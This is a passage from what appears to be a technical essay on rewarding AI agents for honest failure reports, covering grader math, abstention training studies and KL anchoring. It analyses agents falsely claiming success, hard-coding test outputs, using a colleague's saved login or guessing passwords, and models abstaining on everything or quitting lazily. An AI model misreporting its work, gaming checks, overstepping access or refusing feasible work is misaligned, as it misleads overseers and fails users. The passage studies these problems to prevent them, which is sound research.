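An agent that knows it has failed can still announce success. If the grader accepts such a claim with probability $d$, the claim earns $d + (1-d)w$ on average, and a truthful report beats it when

$$a > d + (1-d)w .$$

If a rejected claim receives a reward of 0, a reward of 0.3 for reporting failure exceeds the expected reward for a false claim when the grader accepts fewer than 30% of false claims. If a rejected claim receives $w = -1$, the same report reward is enough when the grader accepts fewer than 65%. With this penalty, even a report that receives 0 has a higher expected reward than a false claim when the grader accepts fewer than half of false claims.

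*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) derives a similar condition for an AI system whose explanations another party may audit. Misreporting has no expected benefit if the probability of detection times the sum of the gain and the loss is at least the gain, after adjusting for the difference in effort between writing an honest report and a false one. With a gain of $1-a$ and a loss of $a-w$, and ignoring the adjustment, this is the inequality above. For agents, though, the adjustment could favor misreporting. "Done" is one word, while a useful failure report has to describe the blocker and what the agent tried, so if the reward penalizes length, the credit for an honest failure report has to be large enough to offset the extra penalty.

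A developer can also lower $d$ by adding checks. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* calculates that if several independent checks catch a false claim with probabilities $s_1, s_2, \dots$, the claim escapes them all with probability $(1-s_1)(1-s_2)\cdots$. Two checks that each catch 80% of false claims would let 4% through. This figure holds only if the checks are independent, and two language models that read the same closing message are likely to miss the same false claims.

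If an agent can't tell whether it has failed, the reward for reporting failure, $a$, also has an upper limit. A false claim earns the same as an attempt that succeeds with probability $d$, so $a$ must exceed $d + (1-d)w$ to make the agent report rather than lie. It must also stay below $p + (1-p)w$ to keep the agent trying honestly. Both conditions can hold only if $d < p$. If wrong results earn 0, honest attempts pass 40% of the time and false claims pass 10%, any reward between 0.1 and 0.4 works. If honest attempts pass 10% of the time and false claims pass 30%, no reward works. Adding an error penalty doesn't help, because it lowers both limits without changing which is higher.

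Here $p$ has to be the probability that an honest attempt passes the check, including when it is mistaken, because the reward depends on passing. If honest mistakes pass as often as false claims do, an honest attempt is always more likely to pass than a false claim, because it may also be correct. The condition $d < p$ fails when the agent has an especially effective way to pass without solving the task, such as hard-coding the expected test outputs.

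The reward for a failure report, $a$, is easier to set when the agent can see its own failures. Honest trying then earns $p + (1-p)a - c$, so the upper limit on $a$ is $1 - c/p$. If honest attempts pass 10% of the time, false claims pass 30% of the time, a wrong result carries no penalty and the effort cost is 0.05, any reward between 0.3 and 0.5 works. With the same numbers, no reward would work if the agent couldn't see its failures.

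### Prices for the expense form

Suppose success on the expense form earns 1, a failure report 0.3, and a wrong result or false claim −1. Each further attempt or check subtracts 0.05 for effort, and the scorer deducts 1 for an unauthorized workaround. Reporting at once earns 0.3, and the alternatives compare as follows.

| Situation | Alternative to reporting at once | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
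| The page is slow, and a refresh would work 90% of the time | Refresh, then report if it fails | 0.88 |
| No confirmation appears after Submit, but the expense is 60% likely to be in the system | Claim success | 0.20 |
| Same | Open the list of expenses, then claim success or report | 0.67 |
| The session has expired, and the grader accepts 40% of false claims | Claim success | −0.20 |
| The session has expired, and a password guess would work 1% of the time | Guess, then report if it fails | −0.74 |
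| The session has expired, and a colleague's saved login would work 95% of the time | Use the login, then report if it fails | −0.09 |

With these reward values, the agent refreshes a slow page, checks an uncertain submission and reports an expired session. Under all-or-nothing grading with the same effort penalty, claiming success when the confirmation is missing would earn 0.60, while opening the list first would earn 0.55, because the check takes effort and can't raise the reward unless it also shows the agent how to fix the problem.

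Without the deduction for workarounds, using the colleague's login would earn the agent 0.915, three times as much as reporting the failure. Guessing the password would earn 0.257, which is less than reporting only because of the deduction for effort. Without the effort deduction, guessing would earn 0.307, because the agent could still report afterward.

The penalty for a workaround that takes no effort and always works has to be at least $1-a$, or 0.7 here, so that succeeding through someone else's login earns no more than an honest report. If the scorer detects only half of such workarounds, the penalty has to be twice as large. The deduction of 1 would then be too small to stop the agent from using the colleague's login, which would earn 0.415 on average.

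### Who should set the price

The formulas relate rewards and penalties to behavior, but someone has to set their sizes, and the harm an error does depends on who relies on the result. Zong and colleagues give the example of an injured person who asks how long they have to file a complaint for damages. A friend who has only watched lawyer shows should say "I don't know". A friend who has just filed a case in the same court might reasonably answer, especially if the deadline is close and the person can't afford a lawyer. A corporate lawyer who answers outside their expertise may be breaking professional rules.

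A developer who trains with one fixed penalty rewards the model for using the same threshold for all of these people. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes a version of Chow's rule in which the cost of rejection, and therefore the threshold, varies from case to case. An agent developer could likewise penalize a wrong bank transfer more than a wrong restaurant suggestion during training. The model would then have to infer the stakes from the task, or someone would have to state them.

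Stating the reward for a failure report in the prompt would let the user or the company deploying the agent choose it, but models don't yet respond reliably to stated rewards. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on short factual questions, with a threshold for how confident a model should be before answering. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased it. In another test, Moon gave the models the probability that a candidate answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.037.

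The larger models in Zong and colleagues' experiments did change their behavior, but not enough to benefit from it. When told the rewards and penalties, GPT-5 mini answered 56.4% of the questions in the main test and got 35.5% of those answers wrong. That gives a score of about 0.34 per question, less than the 0.40 for abstaining on every question. Zong and colleagues also found that the reward for abstaining had a stronger effect than any other part of their prompt, although mathematically a higher reward for abstaining and a higher penalty for errors are interchangeable. All these results come from prompting models for single answers, without training them on the rewards. They suggest that a model has to learn to use stated rewards, but Terven and colleagues, who trained a model with thresholds in the prompt, did not establish consistent gains from it.

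A company can instead leave the error penalty out of the agent's training and apply it afterward, when deciding whether to withhold the agent's final message. The hospital-records classifier works this way, so a hospital could change the penalty without retraining the agent. This is convenient for agents that only look things up, but an agent that cancels flights may already have cancelled the wrong one by the time its final message is withheld.

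Even the person who bears the consequences of errors and rejections may find it hard to put a number on them. Franc and colleagues note that the two can be measured in different units, as when an error harms a patient and a rejection takes up a doctor's time. That person can instead set a tolerable error rate among the delivered results and maximize the number of results within it, or require a certain coverage and minimize errors. Franc and colleagues prove that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as explicit penalties do, with a threshold on the risk of each case and at most a random choice for cases exactly at the threshold.

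The risk of error a company can allow on a single task is usually higher than its target for the average error rate. Suppose half the tasks carry a 1% risk of error and the other half a 9% risk. A company that tolerates 5% errors on average can let the agent attempt them all. Setting the limit for each task directly at 9% would require an error penalty of about 10, while a limit of 5% on every task would require a penalty of 19.

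*TIAR* (2026) proposes a reward for abstaining that depends on the model's measured success rate. It criticizes the ternary reward for keeping the threshold at 0.5 regardless of how difficult the questions are. In its scheme, the reward for abstaining is 1 when all attempts at a question fail and 0 when half succeed. But the average reward for an attempt is also 0 when half succeed, so abstaining and attempting are still rewarded equally at a success rate of 0.5. The scheme changes how strongly the reward favors abstaining over attempting, or the reverse. This could speed up learning on hopeless questions, but a model that fails every attempt then gets as much reward for abstaining as for a correct answer. With any penalty for effort, it would have no incentive to improve on that question. The scheme also does not account for how much an error would hurt the user, because a success rate measures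 only how hard the question is for the model.

The reward for a report should also depend on what happens next. If the user is at the desk and can sign in within seconds, a report of the expired session is worth nearly as much as a finished task, because it soon leads to one. If nobody reads the report until after the claim deadline, it is worth much less. An agent that reports early to a user at the desk may be using both their time well. A high reward causes trouble when it exceeds the report's value, which is likely if a bare "I couldn't do it" earns as much as a report with evidence that lets someone else continue.

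### Stopping partway through a task

An agent usually chooses between trying and reporting more than once. After each step, it has learned something and must decide whether the next step is worth the effort. Earlier effort doesn't count in that decision, because it is already spent.

Suppose the expense page fails to load. There is an 80% chance that the site is slow, in which case each refresh works half the time, and a 20% chance that it is down. The first refresh has a 40% chance of working. Each failure is evidence of an outage, so the chance that the next refresh works falls to 33%, 25%, 17%, 10% and then 6%. If each refresh lowers the agent's reward by 0.05 and reporting failure earns 0.3, the agent should stop refreshing and report once the chance falls below 7%, which happens after five failed refreshes. If reporting failure earns 0.9, the agent should report without refreshing.

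In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) let a reasoning model abstain after any token for a fixed reward. A small network estimates the expected final reward from the model's internal activations. In their mathematics experiments, this is the probability that the final answer will be correct. When the estimate falls below the abstention reward, the model abstains.

They prove that, with accurate estimates, this rule's expected reward is never lower than that of letting the model finish every answer or of applying the same threshold only once, before the model starts. The rule stops the model only when the expected reward for continuing is below the abstention reward, so stopping always raises the expected reward.

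The rule can still stop too early, because it compares abstaining now with never abstaining. Suppose abstaining earns 0.3 and the model has a 25% chance of solving the problem, but will know whether it can after one more step. The rule abstains immediately, for a reward of 0.3. Taking the extra step and abstaining only if the model can't solve the problem would earn an average of $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.3 = 0.475$. Davidov and colleagues call this the option value of waiting, and it explains why an agent that can try first has such a low threshold. They prove that their rule is the best possible if the underlying model is optimal and there is no KL penalty. In their setting, an optimal model would already produce the right answer wherever one exists, so it would learn nothing by waiting. But an agent has to discover facts about its environment, such as whether a session has expired, so waiting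 is often valuable.

In experiments on competition mathematics, the rule worked well for deciding which attempts to abandon. Phi-3, a small model, solved 16% of the problems. When the rule stopped 90% of the model's attempts, 64% of the remaining answers were correct, compared with 34% for the best method that decided at a fixed point. For a Qwen model that solved 43% of the problems, the figures were 91% and 75%. The models gave single answers without tools, and the network stopped them from outside rather than training them to stop.

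Song and colleagues tested early stopping on their database agents. With an error penalty of 1, it removed 13% of the GPT-4o agent's steps without lowering its score. Across five agents, it removed between 13% and 28% of steps and lowered scores by at most 0.01. At higher penalties it removed 42% of the GPT-4o agent's steps, but mostly on attempts whose answers the system would have withheld anyway. Their score doesn't penalize steps, so they couldn't derive a stopping threshold from it and had to choose one by trial on separate data. A reward that explicitly penalized effort would supply the term needed to derive one.

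Davidov and colleagues assume that abstaining has the same value at every point, and they suggest letting that value depend on how far the model has progressed. This matters more for agents, because their actions can make a later report less valuable. For the agent that cancels a flight before looking for a window seat on the next one, suppose that the reward is 1 for success, 0.3 for a report while the user still has a flight, and −0.5 for a report after the agent has canceled it. If a suitable seat exists half the time, canceling first gets an average reward of 0.25, less than reporting at once. Looking for the seat first, with a penalty of 0.05 for the search, gets 0.60. If the reward for a report were 0.3 in both cases, canceling first would get 0.65, and the reward would favor the agent that leaves half its users without a flight.

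## Training runs with a fixed payment for abstaining

The attempt threshold describes what an ideal model would do under given rewards. Three research groups have trained real models with a fixed reward for abstaining and reported how often the models answered correctly, answered incorrectly or abstained. In all three studies, the models gave single answers and did not act through tools.

### What a separate reward for abstention changes

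In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the argument about guessing by training each model on the same questions with and without a separate reward for "I don't know". They used GRPO to train two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on questions from CRAG, a set of factual questions with up to 50 web pages supplied for each. In one version, a correct answer earned 1 and everything else earned −1, which is all-or-nothing grading with −1 in place of 0. In the other, abstaining earned 0. The prompt allowed abstention in both versions, and a larger language model judged the answers.

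Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. Coverage is the share it attempts, and precision is the share of attempted questions that it gets right. Accuracy is coverage times precision, so it can rise while precision falls. The table gives percentages for Llama on CRAG.

| Training | Accuracy | Wrong | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With web pages: none | 48.8 | 43.5 | 92.3 | 52.9 |
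| With web pages: all-or-nothing | 60.3 | 39.5 | 99.8 | 60.4 |
| With web pages: ternary | 56.6 | 19.4 | 76.0 | 74.5 |
| From memory: none | 40.1 | 44.5 | 84.6 | 47.4 |
| From memory: all-or-nothing | 42.8 | 57.2 | 100.0 | 42.8 |
| From memory: ternary | 38.7 | 16.3 | 55.0 | 70.4 |

All-or-nothing grading almost eliminated abstention, as Kalai and colleagues would predict. When the model answered from memory, this grading raised accuracy by 2.7 points and the share of wrong answers by 12.7 points. Compared with all-or-nothing grading, the ternary reward cut wrong answers by half or more and lowered accuracy by about 4 points. When models could use web pages, the best of the five other trained baselines got 30.6% of the questions wrong.

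Since an abstention earns 0 under the ternary reward, GRPO reinforces it whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones in the group. With one correct answer, three wrong ones and four abstentions, the mean reward is −0.25 and each abstention has an advantage of +0.25 before group normalization. Wei and colleagues say that groups with at least one correct answer discourage abstention, but this group reinforces it. They did find that abstention fell over training in groups with a correct answer and rose in groups without one.

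The habit of abstaining carried over to questions from other sets, but it did not always help. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps of reasoning, the ternary model with web pages got 15.9% wrong, compared with 73.7% for the all-or-nothing model. It also got fewer right, 15.0% instead of 26.1%. It attempted 31% of the questions and answered slightly fewer than half of those correctly, so it would have scored marginally better under its own training reward by abstaining on everything.

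Warning a model about penalties in the prompt takes much less work than training it. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested such warnings on 11 leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The prompt offered 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a loss of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for an error. On 1,273 medical exam questions, no model abstained under any penalty, although the models got between 6% and 36% of the questions wrong. With a penalty of 100, even a 6% error rate gives an average score of about −5. The models also almost never abstained on grade-school arithmetic. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 noted that a question was ambiguous, drafted "I don't know" as the safest reply and then gave a wrong number.

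Stating a penalty had more effect on graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of them with no stated penalty and on 20.8% with a penalty of 100. Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that prompts cannot override what training has rewarded. Their test can't establish the cause, since they didn't train these models. The instruction to "provide an answer that maximizes the expected reward" may also have encouraged answering. The finding is also dated, since OpenAI's figures show gpt-5-thinking-mini abstaining on about half the questions in SimpleQA.

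### Fewer errors or just fewer answers

A model that withheld answers at random would also make fewer errors, but its correct answers would fall in the same proportion and its precision would stay the same. If the all-or-nothing Llama model had randomly reduced its coverage to 76%, it would have been wrong on about 30% of the CRAG questions and right on 46%. The ternary model was wrong on 19.4% and right on 56.6%, which is far better, so it did learn something about which questions to decline.

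Other runs do much worse on this test. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions, with an added "I don't know" option. In one experiment, they first fine-tuned Granite on supervised examples with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know", then trained it with GRPO. With a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, its wrong answers fell from 48.6% to 40%. Its precision rose only from 48.0% to 49.4%, so nearly all of the drop in wrong answers came from answering fewer questions. With a reward of −0.1, wrong answers fell further, to 38%, but precision dropped to 34%.

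Errors can also fall without any abstention. When Jha and colleagues trained Granite on Hendrycks Math, a set of competition problems, it abstained on none of the problems, and its wrong answers fell from 54% to 34% because it solved more of them.

A single combined score can hide these differences. Jha and colleagues report "abstention recall", the number of abstentions divided by abstentions plus wrong answers. A model that declines every question scores 100%. Wei and colleagues use "truthfulness", the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. This is more sensible, but it fixes the value of an abstention at 0. They argue that 0 is also the best training reward for abstaining, because Llama's truthfulness was 37.2 with that reward, compared with 30.8 for a reward of −0.5 and 34.7 for 0.5. But if an abstention is worth half a correct answer to the user, the model trained with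 0.5 scores highest, by about 52 to 49. The comparison therefore doesn't settle how much to reward abstention.

### Thresholds and learned behavior

Mohamadi and colleagues vary the error penalty in their method, Reinforced Hesitation, while the other two groups vary the reward for abstaining. The attempt threshold, $(a-w)/(1-w)$, puts these settings on one scale. For the competition problems in the table, Mohamadi and colleagues used Qwen3.5 4B and the two hardest levels of MATH (the same collection as Hendrycks Math). The Granite and Qwen3 rows come from GRPO training without supervised examples beforehand. Results are percentages.

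| Model and questions | Correct / abstain / wrong | Threshold | Accuracy | Wrong | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, CRAG with pages | 1 / −0.5 / −1 | 0.25 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 85 | 68 |
| Same | 1 / 0 / −1 | 0.50 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 76 | 74 |
| Same | 1 / 0.5 / −1 | 0.75 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 66 | 76 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, MATH | 1 / 0 / 0 | 0 | 88.5 | 11.4 | 100 | 89 |
| Same | 1 / 0 / −1 | 0.50 | 87.6 | 6.3 | 94 | 93 |
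| Same | 1 / 0 / −2 | 0.67 | 85.8 | 6.1 | 92 | 93 |
| Same | 1 / 0 / −5 | 0.83 | 81.8 | 5.2 | 87 | 94 |
| Same | 1 / 0 / −10 | 0.91 | 62.9 | 2.8 | 66 | 96 |
| Granite 3.3 2B, MedMCQA | 1 / −0.5 / −1 | 0.25 | 49.1 | 50.8 | 100 | 49 |
| Same | 1 / −0.25 / −1 | 0.375 | 46.4 | 46.4 | 93 | 50 |
| Same | 1 / 0 / −1 | 0.50 | 15.0 | 6.0 | 21 | 71 |
| Same | 1 / 0.3 / −1 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Qwen3 4B, MedMCQA | 1 / −0.5 / −1 | 0.25 | 60.6 | 39.3 | 100 | 61 |
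| Same | 1 / −0.25 / −1 | 0.375 | 60.0 | 33.3 | 93 | 64 |
| Same | 1 / 0 / −1 | 0.50 | 55.7 | 27.0 | 83 | 67 |
| Same | 1 / 0.3 / −1 | 0.65 | 48.0 | 10.3 | 58 | 82 |

Raising the threshold lowered coverage in every series, but at a threshold of 0.5, coverage ranged from 21% to 94% across models. Much of that difference is reasonable, because a model that solves 88% of its problems has fewer doubtful cases than one that gets half of them wrong.

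The answers a model withholds when the threshold rises provide a more demanding comparison. Chow's relation between errors and rejections implies that these answers should have a chance of being right between the old threshold and the new one. The published rates allow a rough check for the two larger test sets. For example, when the penalty on MATH rises from 5 to 10, correct answers fall by 19.0 points and wrong ones by 2.5, so about 88% of the withheld answers would have been right.

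| Model | Threshold rises | Share of withheld answers that would have been right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, CRAG | 25% to 50% | 13% |
| Llama, CRAG | 50% to 75% | 63% |
| Qwen3.5, MATH | 0% to 50% | 14% |
| Qwen3.5, MATH | 50% to 67% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5, MATH | 67% to 83% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5, MATH | 83% to 91% | 88% |

Four of the six shares fall within the expected range. The 90% share is based on a coverage change of only 2 points. The 13% share suggests that Llama, with a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, kept guessing at questions it should already have declined. Each row compares two separately trained models, so some of the change may reflect differences in skill. Formatting also affects the results, since 1.6% of the unpenalized MATH model's responses were marked wrong for their format, compared with 0.2% with a penalty of 1. Even so, the models seem to have responded to the rewards roughly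 as expected in theory, unlike models that are only told the rewards in a prompt.

The MATH models also did best, or nearly best, under the penalties they had trained with. With a penalty of 10 per error, the model trained for that penalty scored 0.39 per problem, and the model trained without a penalty scored −0.20. Mohamadi and colleagues chose checkpoints using the same problems they report results on, so the absolute scores are probably slightly too high.

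They also compared their models with one trained to state its confidence, withholding its answers when that confidence was below the threshold. With a penalty of 10, that model gave 42.7% correct and 2.6% wrong answers, while the model trained directly on the penalty gave 62.9% and 2.8%. The two methods performed similarly when penalties were small.

A single model that adjusts to the penalty the user states would be more convenient than a separate model for each penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one with penalties drawn at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 and stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but by only 8 percentage points across the whole range, compared with 34 for the separate models. A model that ignores the stated penalty can earn as much as one trained on the average penalty of 3.6, and a model they trained on 3.6 alone did slightly better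 than the one trained on varying penalties. According to their survey of related work, a similar variant in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* did not adapt to the stated threshold either.

### Where a fixed payment failed

Jha and colleagues recommend a reward between about −0.25 and 0.3 for abstaining on multiple-choice questions, but no value in that range worked well for both their models. At a reward of 0.3, Qwen3 cut its wrong answers to 10.3% and still answered 58% of the questions, while Granite abstained on every question. At −0.25, Granite kept answering but barely differed from the untrained model given the same "I don't know" option.

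They attribute Qwen3's resilience to its larger size, but the models' difference in accuracy is a simpler explanation. Before training, Granite got 47% of the questions right and Qwen3 got 68%. If a model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, it should abstain on everything once the threshold passes its average accuracy. A threshold of 0.65 is well above Granite's average and slightly below Qwen3's. So a reward chosen for one model can be quite wrong for another, or for the same model later in training.

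The Qwen3 results are also less encouraging when compared with the untrained model that could abstain, which was right 65.4% of the time and wrong 27.3%. With a reward of 0 for abstaining, the untrained model would average 0.38 per question, while the model trained with that reward averaged 0.29. Only the model trained with a reward of 0.3 for abstaining beat the untrained model when both were scored with the reward used in training, by 0.50 to 0.40. The test set had only about 100 questions, so a share near 50% has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, and neither difference is reliable.

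A collapse into constant abstention can also reduce reward. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B on logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. Penalties of 1 to 10 reduced its wrong answers from about 15% to below 2%. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on every puzzle and scored 0. The model trained with a penalty of 10 would have averaged 0.56 under a penalty of 20, so always abstaining was far from optimal. That model also came close to collapse, as its abstention rate on easy puzzles rose to 97% around training step 80 before returning to 10% by step 300. Whether a run recovers depends on its learning dynamics, which the collapse theorem addresses.

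Faulty checking caused another collapse. When Wei and colleagues replaced the judging model with a simple rule-based check, Llama's wrong answers fell to 3.6%, but its truthfulness score was −3.6, so it gave practically no correct answers. A strict rule presumably rejects many correct answers that are worded differently from the reference, so even a model that knows the answer earns more by abstaining.

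They also tried adjusting the reward to the model's knowledge. Before training, they sampled 256 answers to each question and labeled the question unknown if none was correct. Abstaining on an unknown question then earned 1 instead of 0. Truthfulness on CRAG dropped from 37.2 to 32.7. They suspect that the labels went out of date as the model learned.

The opposite problem appeared on open-ended mathematics. Before training, Granite abstained on 0.03% of the problems, so only about one in 400 groups of eight attempts would contain an abstention. GRPO had almost no abstentions to reinforce, and the abstention rate after training was zero. Jha and colleagues got the model to abstain on such problems only by training it on supervised examples first.

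### From single answers to agents

These experiments show that a model will replace some wrong answers with "I don't know" when the reward favors it. They don't test agents that have already failed at a task, so they can't show whether the same reward would make such an agent admit the failure instead of claiming success.

Abstaining was also easier than writing a useful failure report. In all three studies, the model earned the full reward for a fixed phrase, without having to name a blocker or give evidence. Llama read web pages that the researchers supplied, so it never had to decide whether another search was worthwhile. Researchers have since tried fixed rewards for abstaining on agents that do their own searching, and there is again a risk that the agent gives up on everything.

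The logic puzzles come closest to an agent's work, because the model reasons at length and can stop partway. The abstentions here look less like honest uncertainty, and similar failure reports from an agent would be lazy. On one puzzle, the model trained without a penalty succeeded in every attempt, while the model trained with a penalty of 10 gave up in 72% of its attempts. In a transcript that Mohamadi and colleagues reproduce, the penalized model rules out the same assumption as a successful attempt, then says it is stuck and stops just before the solution. They classified 44 abstentions and found that the model cited time or effort in 59% of them and described a logical impasse in only 14%.

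The experiment encouraged those excuses, though. The prompt told the model to abstain if it couldn't finish within about 4,000 tokens, and the reward penalized overrunning the limit even more than giving a properly formatted wrong answer. Before training, about 90% of attempts at hard puzzles hit the limit. "This is taking too long" may therefore have been a sensible reaction to the budget. An agent with a step limit would face the same incentive if its reward penalized running out of steps more than reporting failure.

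When the model trained with a penalty of 1 abstained, Mohamadi and colleagues gave it the same puzzle again, up to 64 times in all. Correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, and abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%. About four in five of the answers it gave after first abstaining were right, well above the threshold of 0.5, so a single "I don't know" was weak evidence that the model couldn't solve the puzzle. Restarting a puzzle takes only more computation, but an agent that has already canceled the user's flight may not get a second attempt from the same starting point.

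## When the model never produces a report to reward

If no attempt in a GRPO group contains a failure report, the reward for reporting never enters the calculation, however large it is. A model that almost never reports failure can finish training without ever earning that reward.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, calculate how fast a model learns to choose between answering and abstaining, and the same calculation applies to failure reports. Let $q$ be the probability that an attempt ends in a report, $a$ the reward for one, and $\bar r$ the average reward of the other attempts. If $v$ is the model's internal score for reporting, with $q = 1/(1+e^{-v})$, training changes $v$ on average in proportion to

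$$q(1-q)\,(a - \bar r) .$$

The factor $q(1-q)$ is 0.09 for a model that reports failure in 10% of attempts. The Granite model of Jha and colleagues abstained on mathematics 0.03% of the time before training, which gives a factor of 0.0003, so learning begins about 300 times more slowly. Raising the reward $a$ helps little, and with group normalization it may not help at all. If one attempt in a group of eight reports failure and the other seven earn 0, the report's advantage is $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.65, whether it earned 0.1 or 0.9.

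Some agents with tools start out this reluctant to report failure. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested agents on unanswerable questions with a search tool that refused to return results. Search-R1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to use a search engine, abstained in under 1% of episodes. It searched more often and then answered anyway. In 72% of the episodes where it answered wrongly, its reasoning described a finding it had never seen. Even at a 1% abstention rate, only about one in 13 groups of eight attempts would contain an abstention to reward.

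### Twenty runs of the same training

A model that starts out reporting its failures can also stop doing so. Feng and colleagues studied this with Countdown, a puzzle in which four numbers are combined to reach a target. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 865 correct solutions and 135 failure reports. They then trained it in 20 separate runs of 300 steps each, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the puzzles and the sampling of attempts. They rewarded the model for solving the puzzle and used no KL penalty.

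They tested each trained model on 20 puzzles that the starting model had failed and honestly reported failing. The trained models solved between 34.0% and 49.0% of their attempts. Rewarding success alone put almost no constraint on disclosure, the share of failed attempts in which a model admitted failure, which ranged from 25.7% to 90.3%. The starting model disclosed 67.7% of its failures on these puzzles, and the trained models averaged 62.8%, with ten above the starting rate and ten below.

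The choice of test puzzles doesn't explain the spread, because the disclosure rate ranged from 13% to 93% on the full set of 100. When the models didn't admit failure, they either stopped without comment or claimed success. They falsely claimed success in 9% to 28% of failures, depending on the run.

Tiny differences in computation changed the result. In six runs, Feng and colleagues kept the seed, data and objective the same and changed only how the hardware divided each batch, which affects rounding. Disclosure ended between 18.6% and 84.8%. Repeating a run with the same division reproduced it exactly. They also saved a run halfway through and continued it ten times with different random sampling. Disclosure ended between 11.2% and 88.0%, the widest range in eight such tests.

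The same instability occurs in behavior unrelated to admitting failure. The researchers taught the model to begin half its responses with "Thanks for the question", with no rule for which half, and after training the phrase appeared in anywhere from 0% to 90% of responses. When a marker in the prompt determined whether the phrase should appear, 19 of 20 runs followed the rule perfectly at the end of training, although the reward ignored it. A developer who wants reliable failure reports should therefore make clear during training when a report is due, even before deciding how much to reward one.

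Disclosure ended at 0% in at least one of 19 runs with a 7B model and at least one of 20 runs on a shortest-path task, according to the main detector, which searches for a fixed list of phrases. When the researchers continued three of the small Countdown runs to 600 steps, disclosure fell to 3.9%, 0% and 0%. A broader detector still found admissions in 10% to 22% of failures, so part of that decline was a change in wording. Small tests with Gemma and Phi models didn't show the same large spread, so the problem isn't universal. All these experiments used single answers, without tools.

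### Where a report breaks off

To report a failure, a model has to check its answer, begin a report and complete the admission. It can fail at any of these stages. Feng and colleagues found that models solving small number-grid puzzles rarely checked their answers until the training data included examples of checking.

On Countdown, the models nearly always reached a point where a report could begin, but often didn't begin one. The researchers cut failed attempts off at that point and let the models continue. In the main set of runs, restarting with nothing added raised the average admission rate from 71% to 76%, and adding the blank line that preceded reports in the fine-tuning examples raised it to 83%. Adding a message that the answer was wrong made no clear further difference, but supplying the first two words of the report raised the rate by another 14 points on average across a related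 set of tests. In this format, helping the models start the report mattered more than giving them evidence of failure. That may not hold elsewhere, since the blank line came from the fine-tuning data and the models almost never produced it at that point on their own.

The researchers also tested whether reports were declining because they shared the blame for wrong answers. A three-pair pilot had suggested that shielding the report from that blame helps, but larger follow-ups did not confirm it. The changes were +0.05 with 15 pairs and +0.04 with 20 pairs on Countdown, and -0.01 with 20 pairs on the shortest-path task, all within the margin of error. Removing the blame for failed attempts altogether lowered the solve rate by about 6 points and didn't detectably reduce the spread in disclosure. GRPO does misplace blame, but that doesn't explain why these runs differed so much.

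Rewarding disclosure directly was more effective, as long as some disclosure remained. In three Countdown training runs, which shared one seed, a direct reward could create or restore failure reports if the model could still sample them. In a small set of experiments on writing Python functions, the model could state whether its code passed the tests. Once failure reports had vanished from its samples, the reward alone produced none that matched the true test results. These experiments are too small to show how often a reward would restore reporting, but the second result is what the formula above predicts as $q$ approaches zero.

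### Anchoring failed attempts to the starting model

If a reward can't revive reports that have vanished, a developer can try to keep them from vanishing. Feng and colleagues did this with a KL penalty that applies only to incorrect attempts in a valid format. For each token of such an attempt, let $\rho$ be the probability that the starting model gives the token, divided by the probability that the current model gives it. The penalty is proportional to

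$$\beta\,(\rho - \ln\rho - 1) ,$$

which is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. They set $\beta$ to 0.04 before seeing any results. Successful attempts carry no penalty, so the model remains free to learn from them.

The table compares runs with and without this anchor. The spread is the standard deviation of disclosure across runs.

| Setting | Spread with anchor, as a share of spread without | Average disclosure | Change in solve rate |
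|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B model, 20 pairs | 47% | 63% → 68% | −6.0 points |
| Shortest path, 1.5B model, 20 pairs | 30% | No clear change | −8.3 points |
| Countdown, 7B model, 19 pairs | 32% | 32% → 80% | +6.9 points |

Anchoring made disclosure more consistent in every setting, but the small models solved fewer problems. Part of the gain in consistency came from slower learning. Still, the spread was 36% smaller in anchored Countdown runs than in unanchored ones at an earlier step, where the solve rates were similar. The 7B model didn't solve fewer problems with anchoring, and its false success claims fell from 27% to 14% of failures. That is one model on one task, so it doesn't show that the drop in solve rate disappears with scale.

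Feng and colleagues tested whether they could anchor only the words of the report and leave the reasoning free to change. They detected no benefit from anchoring the end of the attempt or just 16 tokens around the point where a report could begin. Anchoring only the failed reasoning stabilized reporting nearly as well as full anchoring, but it also limited puzzle-solving nearly as much, because the model needed to change that reasoning to solve more puzzles.

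An anchor preserves the starting model's behavior, so if that model never reports failure, the anchor helps keep it that way. Che and colleagues prove that, in a choice between two actions, the pull of the usual KL penalty fades as one action's probability approaches zero, just as the reward's does. So it is safer to anchor from the beginning than to add an anchor after reports have disappeared.

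### Supervised examples and prompts

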